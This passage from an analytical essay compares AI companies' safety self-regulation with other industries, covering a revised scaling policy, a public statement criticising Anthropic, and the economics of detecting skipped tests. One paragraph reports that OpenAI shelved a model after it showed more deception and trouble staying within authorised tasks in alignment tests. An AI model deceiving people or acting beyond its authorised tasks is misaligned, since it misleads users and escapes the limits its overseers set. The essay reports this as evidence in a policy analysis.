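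The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety. They were also among the richest and most closely watched companies, which could explain their scores even if membership had no effect. The scores also don't show whether a company changed its practices because of its promises, since Wang and colleagues had no comparison with what it would have done without them.

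### A dropped promise and a shelved model

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to remove its commitments to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

Anthropic had originally made these commitments without a threat from a regulator. Short and Toffel found that firms were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves under that condition, and also when inspectors watched them closely, but no inspector was watching Anthropic closely. The company's argument also resembles the free-rider problem in the chemical industry's self-regulation.

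Customers didn't obviously penalize the change. Claude reached the top of the App Store at the end of the same month. Most people who switched to it were probably thinking of surveillance and weapons, and many may never have heard of the pause commitments. The public seems to have cared much more about a conspicuous stand on one issue than about a retreat on a less familiar one. This is only one case, and Claude might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the commitments.

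OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

Holding back a finished product is better evidence of a working safety process than publishing a policy, because it costs the company sales. OpenAI's reason for doing so is less clear. Managers may have feared a scandal, a lawsuit or a regulator, or thought the release would be wrong. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because a model that deceives people is a worse product. There would be stronger evidence against the prediction about third parties if a developer shelved a model because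 it endangered other people, even though its customers would have loved it.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) while racing to build it first. They also accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center cited the dropped pause commitments and said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

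The timing brought publicity but gave investors only a day to react before trading began, much like NGO campaigns launched on the day of an annual meeting.

The coalition was also unusually broad. Constantin reports that it included AI safety researchers and "accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. This makes the criticism harder to dismiss as one faction's view, but the signatories would not all want the same remedy. The statement condemns the company without setting conditions for regaining trust. Braithwaite's theory of shaming predicts that such criticism will improve conduct less than a demand the company could meet, such as to restore a particular commitment.

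The criticism could discourage safety promises. The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. King found that activists tend to target admired companies. Critics can't accuse a developer of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one, so other developers may conclude that promising less is safer.

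If the statement works as its organisers hope, Anthropic will probably restore some commitments or accept outside checks on its research, and applicants with other offers will probably become more reluctant to join. If it backfires, Anthropic and its competitors will talk less about safety without changing their conduct. A few weeks is too short a time to tell which effect it has had.

### Where the comparison is weakest

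Most of the evidence about other industries comes from hundreds or thousands of companies. Only a handful build frontier models, so researchers will have few cases to compare, and each scandal could affect the whole industry. Claude gained from ChatGPT's losses during the boycott, but a serious accident might make the public distrust every developer, as Bhopal did for chemical companies. The small number of firms could then help, because each would have a strong reason to watch the others, as nuclear plant operators do. But AI developers compete much more intensely than those operators did.

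AI developers also release new products much faster than aviation or chemical companies do. A new model gives the press something else to write about and lapsed customers a reason to return. Frequent releases also make repeat offences hard to count. If a company withdraws a deceptive model and its successor deceives people in a different way, researchers will have to decide whether the company failed to fix the first fault or made a new one.

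The chance of exposure may matter most. Analysts could estimate within days how many people had deleted ChatGPT, but outsiders can't see how a model behaves when its developer uses it internally, or which tests the company skipped. Suppose skipping some tests saves a developer $1 billion, and the chance that anyone finds out is 5%. Penalties and lost business would have to exceed $20 billion to deter the developer, which is more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

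Critics often depend on developers to reveal their own failures, and harsh treatment of those who do gives the rest a reason to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring companies that make public commitments to publish evidence that others can verify. Business customers could also supply some independent evidence, because many keep their own records of what an AI system did on their computers. Like the hospital records in Michigan, these could show how many incidents a developer had failed to report, but only for models it had already released.
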